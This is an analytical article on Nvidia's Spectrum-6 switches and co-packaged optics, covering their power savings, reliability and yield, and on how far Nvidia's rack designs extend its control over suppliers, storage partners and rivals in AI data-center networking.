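Spectrum-6 is only starting to arrive. In July, Nvidia said only that the companies on its list of early adopters "will be among the first" to install it, although Tarre describes them as early users. Nvidia expected CoreWeave, Microsoft and Nebius to be among the first to offer Vera Rubin systems connected by the new switches.

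CoreWeave is the furthest along with Spectrum-X Multiplane. Nvidia said in an August 24 post that CoreWeave had put it into production to connect Vera Rubin racks, but elsewhere in the post Nvidia wrote that CoreWeave "is deploying" it. Nvidia did not give the number of GPUs or planes, or any measured performance.

Dotson (2026) reported in October, in *Nvidia tackles AI factory scaling bottlenecks with open rack designs*, that Meta plans to use Spectrum-6 in its next AI network, which will connect directly to Vera Rubin systems. Meta had already planned in 2025 to build Nvidia's Spectrum chips into switches that it designs itself and runs on its FBOSS software.

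## Co-packaged optics in the switches

Nvidia sells Spectrum-6 switches with two kinds of optics, the parts that turn electrical signals into light. Some switches take plug-in optical modules, and others have the optics built in beside the switch chip, a design called co-packaged optics. By Nvidia's figures, the built-in version saves about 60 watts per GPU, or roughly 3% of the GPU's own power. Fewer broken links may be the larger benefit, but the best public evidence for that comes from another company's switches.

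### How a plug-in module works

At 200 gigabits a second per lane, copper cables reach two meters at most, so links between racks run over glass fiber. Most switches convert electrical signals to light in a module that slides into a cage on the front panel. The switch chip sits 15 to 30 cm behind the panel, according to *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2026).

The signal loses up to 22 decibels as it travels from the chip, across the circuit board and through a connector into the module, according to Nvidia's *Scaling AI Factories with Co-Packaged Optics for Better Power Efficiency*. Decibels are logarithmic, so a loss of 22 decibels leaves only 10^−2.2, or 0.6%, of the signal's power.

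Each pulse carries two bits by taking one of four levels, which are hard to tell apart when the signal is weak and blurred. A digital signal processor (DSP) in the module works out which level each pulse had, corrects the timing and produces a clean copy. The module uses that copy to vary the light from a laser. At the other end of the fiber, a detector turns the light back into current, and a second DSP cleans up the signal before it crosses another circuit board.

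Patel and colleagues estimate that the DSP accounts for about half of a module's power. The switch chip also needs stronger output circuits to push the signal across the circuit board. Much of the power is therefore used to move the signal across the board rather than to send light down the fiber.

### Moving the optics next to the chip

In a co-packaged switch, the optical engine, which converts between electricity and light, sits on the same package as the switch chip. The electrical path shrinks to a few centimeters or less, and the loss falls to about 4 decibels, so 40% of the signal's power arrives. The link no longer needs a DSP and can use weaker output circuits. Nvidia also advertises this improvement as "63x better signal integrity", since a difference of 18 decibels is a factor of 63.

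The lasers stay off the package because repeated heating and cooling ages them. Nvidia puts them in separate modules that technicians can swap without disturbing the rest of the switch. Each module has eight lasers, and each laser supplies four lanes. A single-chip Spectrum-6 switch has 16 of these modules, or 128 lasers, while plug-in modules with one laser per lane would need 512.

These lasers shine steadily, so every lane also needs a modulator to put data on the beam. Nvidia uses a micro-ring modulator, a tiny silicon loop beside the channel that carries the light. Light of one wavelength leaks from the channel into the ring. A small voltage shifts that wavelength, which makes the beam left in the channel brighter or dimmer. Rings take much less space than other common modulators, so several rows of them fit in one package. But heat also shifts the wavelength, and a switch chip gives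 off a lot of heat. Nvidia credits the chipmaker TSMC with helping to control this in mass production, but gives no figures.

TSMC builds each engine by stacking an electronic chip and a photonic chip in a process called COUPE. The current version bonds a 6-nanometer electronic chip to a 65-nanometer photonic one, according to Creative Strategies' *TSMC COUPE*. Tiny lenses let light enter through the surface instead of the edge, which makes the fibers easier to align.

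The Spectrum-X package has 32 engines of 3.2 terabits a second each, all soldered in place. In Nvidia's InfiniBand version, the engines sit in groups of three on small assemblies that plug into sockets.

### The power saved

A 102.4-terabit switch has 64 ports of 1.6 terabits a second. Nvidia now lists 25 watts per port for plug-in modules and 5 watts for co-packaged optics. With every port in use, plug-in modules need 64 × 25 = 1,600 watts and co-packaged optics need 64 × 5 = 320 watts. The claim of five times the power efficiency is based on this difference and covers only the optics, not the switch chip.

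Other published figures give smaller ratios. The table scales them to the same switch, assuming that power rises in proportion to bandwidth:

| Source of the figures | Plug-in, per 1.6 terabits/s | Co-packaged, per 1.6 terabits/s | Ratio | Saving per switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, current | 25 W | 5 W | 5.0 | 1,280 W |
| Nvidia, 2025 | 30 W | 9 W | 3.3 | 1,344 W |
| Patel and colleagues, for Nvidia's InfiniBand switch | 33 W | 9 W | 3.7 | 1,536 W |
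| Meta, for a Broadcom switch | 30 W | 10.8 W | 2.8 | 1,229 W |

The ratio varies from 2.8 to 5, but the saving is always between 1.2 and 1.5 kilowatts, which an operator can use for something else. TechPowerUp reported that Nvidia's 9 watts in 2025 consisted of 7 for the optical engine and 2 for the laser. The new total of 5 watts is lower than the old figure for the engine alone. Nvidia doesn't explain the change, so the two totals may not count the same parts.

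The GPU network of a Vera Rubin POD needs about 54 switches by the earlier estimate, or three switch ports per GPU. A saving of 20 watts per port comes to 60 watts per GPU, or 69 kilowatts across the POD's 1,152 GPUs. Those GPUs use 2.3 megawatts at an assumed 2 kilowatts each, so the saving would power about 34 more. A site with 100,000 GPUs and a two-tier network would save 6 megawatts, while its GPUs would use 200 megawatts. A third tier of switches would add two ports per GPU and raise the saving to 10 megawatts.

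Optical power across the whole network falls by less than a factor of five because the GPUs' adapters still use plug-in modules, as they did when Nvidia demonstrated its InfiniBand version with GB300 racks. A two-tier network has four optical ends per GPU, three on switches and one on the GPU's adapter. Replacing the three on the switches with co-packaged optics cuts the optical power per GPU from 100 to 40 watts, a factor of 2.5. According to Nvidia's description of the POD, the switch trays inside the STX and CPU racks also keep their plug-in sockets.

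Patel and colleagues reach a similar result for the previous generation. In a cluster of 200,000 GB300 GPUs with a three-tier network, plug-in modules use 17 of the cluster's 435 megawatts. Co-packaged switches would lower the network's power by 23%, but the network uses 9% of the total, so the cluster would save about 2%. It would save 4% if the operator also removed a tier, though a multiplane network with plug-in modules can also remove a tier.

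Nvidia has presented the saving as much larger. *Co-Packaged Silicon Photonics Switches for Gigawatt AI Factories* (Shainer, 2025) puts the optical network's power at 10% of the computing equipment's, twice the share in the POD example. One slide shows about three times as many GPUs for the same power. Its chart counts only the power of the optics, so a site with a fixed power supply could not run three times as many GPUs.

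### How often the links fail

StorageReview's *NVIDIA Spectrum-X Ethernet Photonics Enters Full Production With 4x Fewer Lasers* argues that reliability matters more than power for most operators. A failed link can interrupt a training job on thousands of GPUs, and the interruption soon costs more than a few watts of power.

Nvidia's reliability claim has changed several times. In 2025, Nvidia claimed ten times the "resiliency" of plug-in modules, which it attributed to having fewer parts that could fail. By July 2026, it was claiming ten times the mean time between incidents, presumably also compared with plug-in modules. On its current page about the technology, Nvidia claims 15 times the reliability of plug-in modules. It does not define an incident or publish the failure rates behind any of these figures.

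Nvidia also claims that links run five times longer without flapping (briefly dropping out). The comparison is with "off-the-shelf Ethernet solutions", so some of the gain could come from parts of Spectrum-X other than the optics.

A tenfold improvement requires better lasers and engines, not just fewer lasers. With a quarter as many lasers of the same quality, failures would be a quarter as frequent, but each would stop four lanes instead of one, so the average number of lanes lost would stay the same. Shainer claims the lasers are 13 times more reliable.

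Meta has published the most useful data, from a test of 15 Broadcom switches with co-packaged optics. Broadcom (2025) reported no link flaps in the first million port-hours, counting each 400-gigabit port separately. According to Patel and colleagues, Meta put the mean time between failures at 2.6 million hours after 15 million port-hours, compared with 0.5 to 1 million for plug-in modules. The advantage is between 2.6 and 5.2 times, well below Nvidia's 10 or 15. Meta's estimate is based on only about six failures (15 divided by 2.6), so the true failure rate could easily be twice or half the measured rate.

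Even a gain of that size would be valuable at a large site. The switches for 100,000 Rubin GPUs have as much bandwidth as 1.2 million 400-gigabit ports. Meta's overall failure rate for one common type of plug-in module was one per 550,000 hours. At that rate, an optical link somewhere at the site would fail every 28 minutes, compared with every 2.2 hours at the rate Meta measured for co-packaged optics.

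Patel and colleagues caution that Meta ran the test in a lab, where temperatures vary less than in a working data center. Converge Digest's *Optica Executive Forum* (2026) reports that Meta has since passed 50 million device-hours in a second phase of testing. Early results still favored co-packaged optics, but Meta's Drew Alduino said the data was not yet mature. The report also quotes Alduino as saying that "what really matters is whether the link stays up", rather than how many parts fail, because firmware faults and brief resets can interrupt a link even when every part works.

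The cloud company Lambda runs the first large site with Nvidia's version, using co-packaged InfiniBand switches to connect more than 10,000 GB300 GPUs in Quebec. Lambda measured the same throughput as with plug-in modules, and latency was 3.8% lower within a rack and 10.1% lower across a pod (Rojas, 2026, *Lambda connects 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs with NVIDIA photonics switches*). The optics ran at a median of 36°C instead of 51°C, which should help them last longer. But Rojas gives no failure counts, so the deployment doesn't yet confirm the reliability claim.

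### Repairs

A technician can replace a plug-in module in seconds, but a fault in co-packaged optics can mean pulling out the whole switch, according to ServeTheHome's *Broadcom CPO Reliability Testing with TH5-Bailly*. Nvidia addresses this by putting the lasers, which fail more often than other optical parts, in replaceable modules. If an engine fails in a Spectrum-X switch, however, the operator would probably have to swap the switch and send it away for repair, because the engines are soldered down. The InfiniBand version has sockets that should make that repair easier, which is another reason to be careful about applying Lambda's experience to Spectrum-6.

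One failed optical engine stops 16 lanes, but a network with several planes limits the damage. With eight planes, 16 GPUs would each lose an eighth of their bandwidth. Removing the leaf switch to fix the fault would reduce bandwidth by an eighth for all 256 GPUs connected to it.

Operators also have to keep whole switches as spares instead of modules. Alduino argues that the risk of losing a large part of a cluster forces a company to install extra equipment, and that any comparison should include its cost.

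### Suppliers and yield

Plug-in modules follow common standards, so many suppliers can compete for a buyer's order, whereas co-packaged optics come with the switch. Patel and colleagues estimate that filling Nvidia's InfiniBand switch with plug-in modules costs about $72,000, while the engines and lasers that replace them cost $35,000 to $40,000 to supply. But if the switch vendor takes a 60% gross margin, the buyer would pay $80,000 to $90,000. They still expect co-packaged optics to lower the total cost of a complete three-tier cluster by about 3%.

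Nvidia also depends on a small number of suppliers. StorageReview lists one company for each stage: TSMC for the photonic chips, SPIL for packaging and testing, Lumentum for the laser chips, TFC Communication for the laser modules and Foxconn for the finished switches. Creative Strategies regards TSMC as the only chipmaker with every step of the engine process in-house, which would make it especially hard to replace.

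Yield, the share of finished products that work, is hard to keep high because each package needs 32 working engines. If each engine had a 99% chance of working after assembly, only 0.99³², or 72%, of packages would be free of faults. At 99.9%, the share would be 97%. Nvidia tests every engine before soldering it on and claims a "guaranteed 100% yield", but these tests can't prevent damage during soldering or a badly aligned fiber.

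In June, the trade press article *CPO delays may shift AI networking demand, not derail it* (Liu, 2026) described concerns about inconsistent yields. Nvidia has since announced full production of the Spectrum-X version, but in September *CPO nears mass production* (Tu, 2026) still listed yield, alignment and repairs among the obstacles.

### Which version customers are taking

Plug-in modules can also provide some of the power saving. Andy Bechtolsheim, a co-founder of the switch maker Arista, favors linear pluggable optics, which leave out the DSP and let the switch chip drive the optics directly, according to APNIC's *Co-Packaged Optics* (2025). In the three-tier cluster that Patel and colleagues modeled, these modules would cut network power by 16%, more than two-thirds of what co-packaged optics would save. But they have not been widely adopted so far.

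Arista has also announced XPO, a denser plug-in module that is easier to maintain than co-packaged optics and could reach mass production sooner, according to DIGITIMES's *Competing Paths in Data Center Optics* (2026). A compromise called near-packaged optics puts a removable engine close to the chip but not on its package. Analysts expect near-packaged optics to sell in volume until the end of the decade, according to James's *Near-packaged optics (NPO) gains ground as the industry hedges* (2026).

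Nvidia did not say in July which optics the first Spectrum-6 customers had chosen. It names CoreWeave, Lambda, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle as first adopters of the co-packaged version, and StorageReview adds IBM Cloud and Nebius. Neither list includes quantities, and the companies named may also be buying plug-in switches. The market researcher TrendForce found that Nvidia had started shipping the co-packaged switches to selected partners, according to Telecompaper's *Nvidia and Broadcom ramp up CPO switch production*.

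Plug-in modules are probably still the more common choice. In January, Patel and colleagues expected few large cloud companies to adopt the first co-packaged switches quickly, and they saw those switches mainly as practice for scale-up links, which join GPUs into one machine. Optics would let Nvidia extend those links across several racks, which is too far for copper.

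## How far the racks extend Nvidia's control

Nvidia's control over both racks starts in the compute rack. A standard NVL72 comes with Nvidia network adapters and BlueField-4 processors, which can do more when connected to another Nvidia device. Buyers can replace most of the equipment outside the compute rack. The switches are the easiest Nvidia part to replace, because rival chips are just as fast. The STX design leaves more of the business to other companies, but they have to build on a processor that only Nvidia sells.

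### Who supplies each layer

| Layer | Supplier in the Vera Rubin design | Can a buyer use another maker's part? | What the buyer loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | Nvidia | Usually only by buying a different compute rack | NVLink and software written for Nvidia GPUs |
| CPU | Nvidia | Not in a standard NVL72, but Intel and AMD servers can run agents' tools | Vera's claimed speed on those tools |
| Adapter and DPU | Nvidia | Mainly the largest cloud companies | Nvidia's choice of path for each packet, or the GPU server's end of CMX |
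| Switch | Nvidia | Yes, for the network between racks | The switch's part in Spectrum-X routing |
| Storage processor | Nvidia | Yes, with an x86 server and an RDMA adapter, but the result isn't STX | BlueField's hardware functions and Nvidia's tested design |
| Flash | Drive makers such as Micron, Samsung and Kioxia | Yes, if the server maker has tested the drive | Little |
| Storage software | Companies such as Dell, IBM, NetApp, VAST Data and WEKA | Yes | Time spent moving data that must last |
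| Serving software | Nvidia's Dynamo, with engines such as vLLM | Yes | Dynamo's joint control of requests and caches |
| Rack design | Nvidia, with builders such as Supermicro and QCT | Another builder, yes, but another design is harder | Shared power, cooling and copper spine |

The adapters matter most because both racks depend on them. ConnectX-9 does part of the routing in Spectrum-X, and the BlueField-4 in each compute tray runs one end of CMX. Replacing a switch or a flash server affects only one of the two systems.

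A customer who replaced the SPX racks and bought all 54 or so GPU network switches from another company would still have Nvidia switches in the POD, because Spectrum-6 trays are built into the STX and CPU racks. To avoid those trays, the customer would have to fit another maker's tray to the spine or put the servers in ordinary racks with separate cables.

STX also brings Nvidia into the market for storage-server CPUs, which have traditionally been x86 chips from Intel and AMD. Intel has 45.3% of the overall data-center CPU market and AMD has 29.7%, according to *NVIDIA Engineers the Agentic Data Center* (Burke, 2026), an analysis for the research firm Futurum. Each STX flash server uses two Nvidia Vera CPUs, so a rack of 16 servers has 32 CPUs that might otherwise have come from Intel or AMD.

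The one way to replace the GPU and stay in Nvidia's rack is to use NVLink Fusion. It lets other companies connect their own processors to Nvidia's links, and Nvidia is working with the chip designer MediaTek to extend its racks to custom AI chips, according to the results announcement reprinted in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*. A cloud company that took this route would stop buying Nvidia's most expensive part but would depend on its links for longer.

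### Parts, interfaces and approved designs

Nvidia can control a layer by selling the part, by setting the interface that other parts have to use, or by certifying which complete designs work. The only seller of a part can raise its price or decide who gets it first. A company that controls an interface can change it and support its own hardware first. Certification gives less control because customers can ignore it, but many would rather not test a large system themselves.

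Nvidia's parts probably account for a small share of an STX rack's cost. If each storage processor cost $10,000, an illustrative figure, the 32 in a rack would cost $320,000, or about 7% of the $4.6 million for 23 PB of flash at $200 a terabyte. But a partner can't ship an STX server without the processors, and it can buy them only from Nvidia, while several companies make flash.

The interfaces to an STX rack are partly open. A GPU server reaches the storage through a NIXL plug-in, which any storage company can write, and the data travels by RDMA. But DOCA runs only on Nvidia's processors. A storage company that uses DOCA Memos to find cache blocks, or DOCA Vault to restrict access to files, would have to rewrite that part of its product for another company's DPU, and its customers would have to rewrite their security rules. Burke argues that buyers of BlueField-4 STX therefore accept Nvidia's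 software as the enforcement layer for everything their agents read and write.

Nvidia also has considerable influence over the approved design because it writes the STX plans and publishes the list of partners. In the past few months it has added the DSX POD, a reference design for a complete Vera Rubin AI factory. Partners build it in modular containers, then assemble and validate the system before delivery. An operator can still install a different storage system, but then has to do that validation, and the suppliers can blame each other when something fails.

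Nvidia sells nearly every part of SPX: the switch chip, the finished switch, the adapters and the cables. It can also supply the optics inside the switch. But the basic interface is Ethernet, which no single company controls. A packet can travel from one ConnectX-9 adapter to another through a Broadcom switch without any special arrangement.

Nvidia's interface matters for the features added on top. Nvidia's Adaptive RDMA transport needs both an Nvidia adapter and an Nvidia switch, whereas MRC also works with other makers' switches. The clearest measured drawback of MRC is that recovering from a broken link at the adapter takes seconds instead of milliseconds. For a long training job, a delay of a few seconds is tolerable once a day but not every few minutes.

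Certification has less effect on SPX than on STX. Large operators test their own networks and have used Ethernet switches from several companies for years. Certification probably matters more to a company installing its first AI cluster, which may have nobody on staff who can find out why 1,152 GPUs are running at half speed.

### The case for designing everything together

Nvidia describes its approach as "vertically integrated, horizontally open". It designs the chips, systems and software together, but supports standard Ethernet, open protocols, open network operating systems and many manufacturers. Nvidia says customers would otherwise assemble separate parts and tune them afterward.

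Networking provides good evidence for part of this. Choosing paths and setting sending rates both depend on fast, detailed information about the network, which is easier to provide when one company controls both ends of the link. But AMD adapters and Broadcom switches running MRC also did far better than ordinary Ethernet, so joint design seems to explain the very fast recovery from failures better than it explains the whole gain.

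The case is weaker for storage because Nvidia hasn't published a comparison between STX and a well-built x86 server with RDMA. Nvidia has much less evidence for STX, which ties its partners to a single processor, than for SPX, the rack that customers can replace most easily.

Faster installation is another possible benefit. Kerravala (2026) reports in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that the largest cloud companies brought Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time they needed for the previous generation. At $5 per GPU-hour, having 1,152 GPUs ready a month earlier is worth about $4.2 million, nearly as much as all the flash in the STX rack priced above. Some of the improvement probably comes from experience, since the operators had already installed one generation of similar racks. The one-month figure is also for compute racks, so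 it doesn't show how long an STX or SPX rack takes to install.

Kerravala sees Nvidia's main advantage in the systems, software and supply chain around its chips. Colette Kress, who became interim chief executive after Huang resigned in November, told investors that the company's supply agreements run through the end of the decade. Because memory chips are scarce, a secure supply may persuade some customers to buy a complete system even if they would prefer to choose the parts.

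Selling complete systems also changes how customers choose. Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, points out that an operator now has to weigh network bandwidth, memory, power, cooling and software alongside GPU speed. A rival with a better switch has to show that the switch improves the output of the whole installation, which is difficult without access to many of Nvidia's newest GPUs.

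### What Nvidia has opened

Nvidia has given its MGX rack designs to the Open Compute Project, the group that also published MRC. The drawings show where the power, cooling and cables go, so several companies can build compatible racks and compete on price and delivery time. The drawings don't include the chips. Competition among rack builders helps customers and also Nvidia, which can sell more processors if racks are cheap and plentiful.

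SONiC, an open-source operating system for network switches, runs on Nvidia's hardware and on switches with Broadcom chips. Operators who use it can change switch suppliers without retraining staff or replacing all their management tools.

In August 2026 Nvidia also opened cuFile, the programming interface of GPUDirect Storage, which lets a program move data directly between storage and a location it specifies in GPU memory. Nvidia moved the code to a separate GitHub organization, with Google, Intel, Meta and itself as the first maintainers, according to Futurum.

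The change lets developers write a version of cuFile that loads data into another company's processor, so programs could use the same commands on that processor and Nvidia's. Futurum suggests watching whether Google, Intel or Meta contribute support for hardware that Nvidia doesn't make. With that support, storage companies could write one product for several kinds of GPU. Until someone adds it, cuFile will be open but work only with Nvidia's hardware.

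Storage-Next, which Nvidia described at the same conference, is a group of more than 40 storage and flash companies, including DDN, Kioxia and Micron. A GPU can issue thousands of storage requests at once, far more than most storage systems are built to handle. The group wants to agree on open standards for how drives and storage systems should respond. Drive makers would benefit because a drive that met the standard could work with any processor that followed it. Nvidia would probably still have a head start, since the members are working from how its GPUs behave.

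Futurum compares this strategy to the early years of CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming GPUs. Nvidia published an interface, other companies built on it, and the chips that ran it best benefited. In this view, the license opens the interface, but the performance that makes it worth using still comes from Nvidia's hardware. The comparison is imperfect because Nvidia still controls CUDA, whereas cuFile has outside maintainers who run or sell competing chips. Those companies can continue with the open code even if Nvidia loses interest.

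Burke finds the same pattern in DSX OS, Nvidia's open-source software for operating AI factories. Anyone can use it, but tuning a site's output per megawatt is much harder with mixed chips than with one known set, so the software will tend to work best on Nvidia equipment. Nvidia's newer design for supervising agents looks similar, combining the open-source OpenShell with Sentry, which enforces the rules and runs on BlueField-4.

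Burke wrote both Futurum articles, so they present one analyst's argument. Futurum says it has worked for many technology companies, including some it names in the articles. Readers can still easily check the argument against the table of layers. The open items are mostly software interfaces and mechanical designs, while the adapter, the DPU and the storage processor each have one supplier.

Burke's stronger claim is that each layer adds to the difficulty of leaving Nvidia, so a competitor has to replace a system instead of a chip. That is true of a customer who uses all the layers. Suppose a cloud company runs DOCA security rules on its compute trays, keeps caches in CMX and uses Nvidia's transport on the network. Changing the adapters would affect all three. If the same company had chosen MRC, an ordinary RDMA store and its own security software, it would mainly have to retest the network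 after changing the adapters. Much of the dependence therefore comes from decisions customers make after buying the hardware.

### The bargain for storage companies

Twelve storage companies, including Dell, HPE, Hitachi Vantara, IBM, NetApp, VAST Data and WEKA, are helping to design STX systems, according to Futurum. In return, they get a place in AI projects that customers plan around Nvidia's equipment. But functions they used to sell could move into Nvidia's processors, software and network, leaving each of them as "a qualified enclosure supplier".

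The severity of the risk depends on what the customer stores. Storage companies have traditionally earned their margins by protecting data, recovering it after a failure, compressing it and finding it quickly. For a KV cache in CMX, most of that work is either unnecessary or done by BlueField. The storage company provides only management tools, rules for sharing space between customers, and the link to durable storage. When the same hardware stores a company's records, all the traditional functions matter.

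Because the cache is disposable, CMX suppliers can also lose customers more easily, and they have little besides a better product or a lower price to keep them. Moving petabytes of company records to a new supplier can take months, and mistakes are expensive. But an operator replacing a CMX supplier can switch off the old servers and let the GPUs rebuild the caches. For a full 1.44 PB server, that takes about $183 of GPU time by the earlier estimate.

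Competition may push those prices down too. AIC, Supermicro and QCT all build flash servers for the same job, with the same Nvidia processors and a similar choice of drives. Futurum says it is unclear whether manufacturers will price STX as a premium product or as a commodity.

Storage companies have so far not relied solely on STX. WEKA offers its context store on standard GPU servers, DDN promotes durable storage for the same caches, and Cloudian had RDMA storage before STX existed. These are marketing positions, but they suggest that several partners could sell a shared context store without Nvidia's storage processor.

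The partners with the most to lose are probably those whose main product is fast access to flash, since STX standardizes that job. Companies such as IBM and Dell also sell servers, services and storage for many other purposes, so they can treat STX as one more product.

### Rival switches, DPUs and racks

Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 and Cisco's Silicon One G300 both forward 102.4 terabits a second, the same as Spectrum-6. Both also have 512 lanes of 200 gigabits a second, so a network of a given size needs the same number of switches with any of the three chips. An operator's choice depends on price, delivery, power, optics and how well the switch works with the adapters.

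Cisco has also joined the companies developing infrastructure for Vera Rubin, and it and Nvidia are planning a new optical module together, according to TechPowerUp's copy of the results announcement. A customer could end up with Cisco switches connected to Nvidia adapters by a jointly designed module.

AMD offers a more complete alternative. Its Helios rack combines its own GPUs with the Vulcano network adapter and the Pensando Salina DPU, giving server makers a second set of parts for moving data, according to Futurum. Adapters in this family can also use Ultra Ethernet. It is unclear whether AMD will build a shared flash tier for context like CMX, but Futurum expects this to become clear when Helios is deployed in 2027. Until then, a Helios customer can use local SSDs or a network store from a company such as WEKA.

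The largest cloud companies have less need for either. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, handles networking, storage and security on its own Nitro cards, and Google designed a similar processor with Intel. Both have spent years writing software for these chips, and replacing them with BlueField would mean maintaining two systems. Futurum considers these companies the hardest for Nvidia to win over. It expects the Storage-Next standards to matter most to ordinary companies and to smaller AI clouds such as CoreWeave and Nebius.

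Burke argues that the leading AI labs and the largest clouds, though among the first customers for Nvidia's new CPUs, can afford to develop their own chips or to buy open networking equipment for one layer at a time. By this argument, a company that wants to weaken Nvidia's position only has to find the layer where Nvidia's product is poor.

Meta writes its own switch software, has published its own RDMA protocol and has tested Broadcom's switches with built-in optics. But it still plans to install more Vera Rubin systems, Vera CPUs, Spectrum-X equipment and BlueField-4 processors, according to Nvidia's November results. Having alternatives presumably helps Meta negotiate prices with Nvidia.

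A small AI cloud rents out Nvidia GPUs because customers ask for them, and it may have a few dozen engineers. It could realistically replace Nvidia's switches, because Arista, Cisco and others sell supported products, but it couldn't realistically design its own DPU. Its best protection against dependence on Nvidia is to choose storage and serving software that also runs without BlueField, even if it starts with STX.

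### Nvidia's share of the market

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centers. These headline figures don't separate networking or storage. A year earlier, networking brought in $8.19 billion and compute $43.03 billion, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*. Networking was therefore 16% of data-center revenue. The same share of the latest data-center revenue would be about $17 billion, though the mix may well have changed.

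Even an exact figure for Nvidia's networking revenue wouldn't measure how well SPX racks are selling, because it includes InfiniBand and the NVLink connections inside compute racks as well as Spectrum-X, according to Futurum's *NVIDIA Q3 FY 2026*. A customer who buys an NVL72 and connects it to Broadcom switches still adds to the total.

Storage is even harder to measure because partners sell the finished STX systems, so most of what customers spend on them will appear in the partners' accounts. Nvidia's share may be small. At the assumed price of $10,000 each, even 100,000 storage processors a quarter would bring in $1 billion, less than 1% of data-center revenue. Nvidia probably values STX more for making its GPUs worth buying than for the income it brings in.

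Ethernet switches are the one part of this market with comparable figures. In the first quarter of 2026, Nvidia became the largest supplier of data-center Ethernet switches by revenue, according to IDC's *NVIDIA Becomes #1 in Datacenter Ethernet Switching* (2026), from the market research firm. The figures for Arista's revenue and for Cisco follow from other numbers in the same report:

| Company | Data-center Ethernet switch revenue | Share |
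|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $2.1 billion | 21.5% |
| Arista | About $2.1 billion | 20.7% |
| Cisco | About $1.8 billion | About 18% |
| All others | About $4 billion | About 40% |

Nvidia leads Arista by less than one percentage point, or roughly $80 million in a $10 billion market. According to *Arista hits first $3B quarter as AI networking demand continues* (Cooney, 2026), Arista has continued to grow and had its first $3 billion quarter by August. That total covers everything Arista sells.

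Nvidia's growth is less certain than its current share. IDC says Nvidia's switch revenue rose 192.7% in a year, which implies about $0.7 billion in the first quarter of 2025. But IDC (2025) originally put that quarter's revenue at $1.46 billion, or 21.2% of the market. IDC appears to have revised its figures since then, as its estimate of the whole data-center market for the quarter also seems to have fallen by about $0.7 billion. Nearly all of that reduction seems to be in Nvidia's revenue.

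Nvidia's share rose from about 12% to 21.5% in a year on the revised figures, but hardly moved on the original ones. The revision could also explain why IDC says Nvidia took first place "for the first time" in 2026, although IDC (2025) had already put its share at 25.9% in the second quarter of 2025, well ahead of Arista's 18.9%.

Morgan (2026) points out in *As Goes AI Compute, So Goes Ethernet Networking* that the totals leave out adapters, DPUs and cables. These are the parts that tie a network most closely to Nvidia. Morgan also thinks higher component prices, especially for memory, account for a fair portion of the market's growth, so revenue has probably risen faster than the number of switches.

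In the narrower market for switches that connect AI servers to each other, Dell'Oro Group, another market researcher, ranks Nvidia a close second to Celestica, a manufacturer that builds switches for cloud companies. Arista would have been very close to both in the first quarter of 2026 if its deferred revenue (money for equipment it hasn't yet counted as sold) were included, and Cisco gained the most share, according to Digital IT News' *Dell'Oro Group Report*. Celestica's lead is a sign that the largest buyers can get switches built to order.

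Nvidia has about a fifth of data-center switch revenue and three strong competitors, so it has not locked down networking in the largest AI data centers, although in July *Nvidia pushes Spectrum-6 Ethernet into gigascale AI factories* (Hsiao, 2026) described it as moving to "lock down the networking layer" there. IDC thinks Nvidia's combination of GPUs and networking wins AI projects in a way that companies selling only network equipment can't match. The effect should be strongest among customers who buy both at once, but none of these rankings count those customers separately.

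Nvidia's gross margin suggests it can charge high prices for its products as a whole. It kept 74.8% of its revenue after production costs in the latest quarter and expects to keep 71% to 72% in the next. Blackwood notes that complete racks combine processors, memory and network parts with different costs, so supplying more of each rack's parts could raise Nvidia's revenue but lower its margin.

### Bundling and the Mellanox purchase

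Nvidia got most of its network technology by buying Mellanox, an Israeli maker of adapters and switches, in 2020. The ConnectX, BlueField and Spectrum product lines all began at Mellanox. The European Commission had approved the purchase without conditions in December 2019.

China's market regulator approved Nvidia's acquisition of Mellanox in April 2020 on the condition that Nvidia not force Chinese customers to buy its GPUs and Mellanox equipment together, or treat customers worse for buying them separately. Nvidia also had to keep its GPUs working with other companies' network equipment. In September 2025 the regulator said a preliminary investigation had found that Nvidia had violated China's antimonopoly law and the conditions of the approval. Nvidia said it complied with the law.

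The case now affects little of Nvidia's business, because the company's current forecast assumes no revenue from data-center compute in China. But the conditions are a useful test for the Vera Rubin racks elsewhere. The SPX rack seems to meet the first condition, since operators already connect Nvidia GPUs through Broadcom switches. It is less clear whether the adapters inside the NVL72 meet it, because most customers get them with the rack whether or not they want Nvidia's network. STX differs from the adapters because customers buy it from a partner and can choose not to.

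Unequal treatment is much harder to detect than a refusal to sell. Nvidia could discount GPUs for customers who also buy its switches, or deliver scarce compute racks to them first. Large customers negotiate prices and delivery dates in private, so outsiders can't easily tell whether buying the racks separately costs more.
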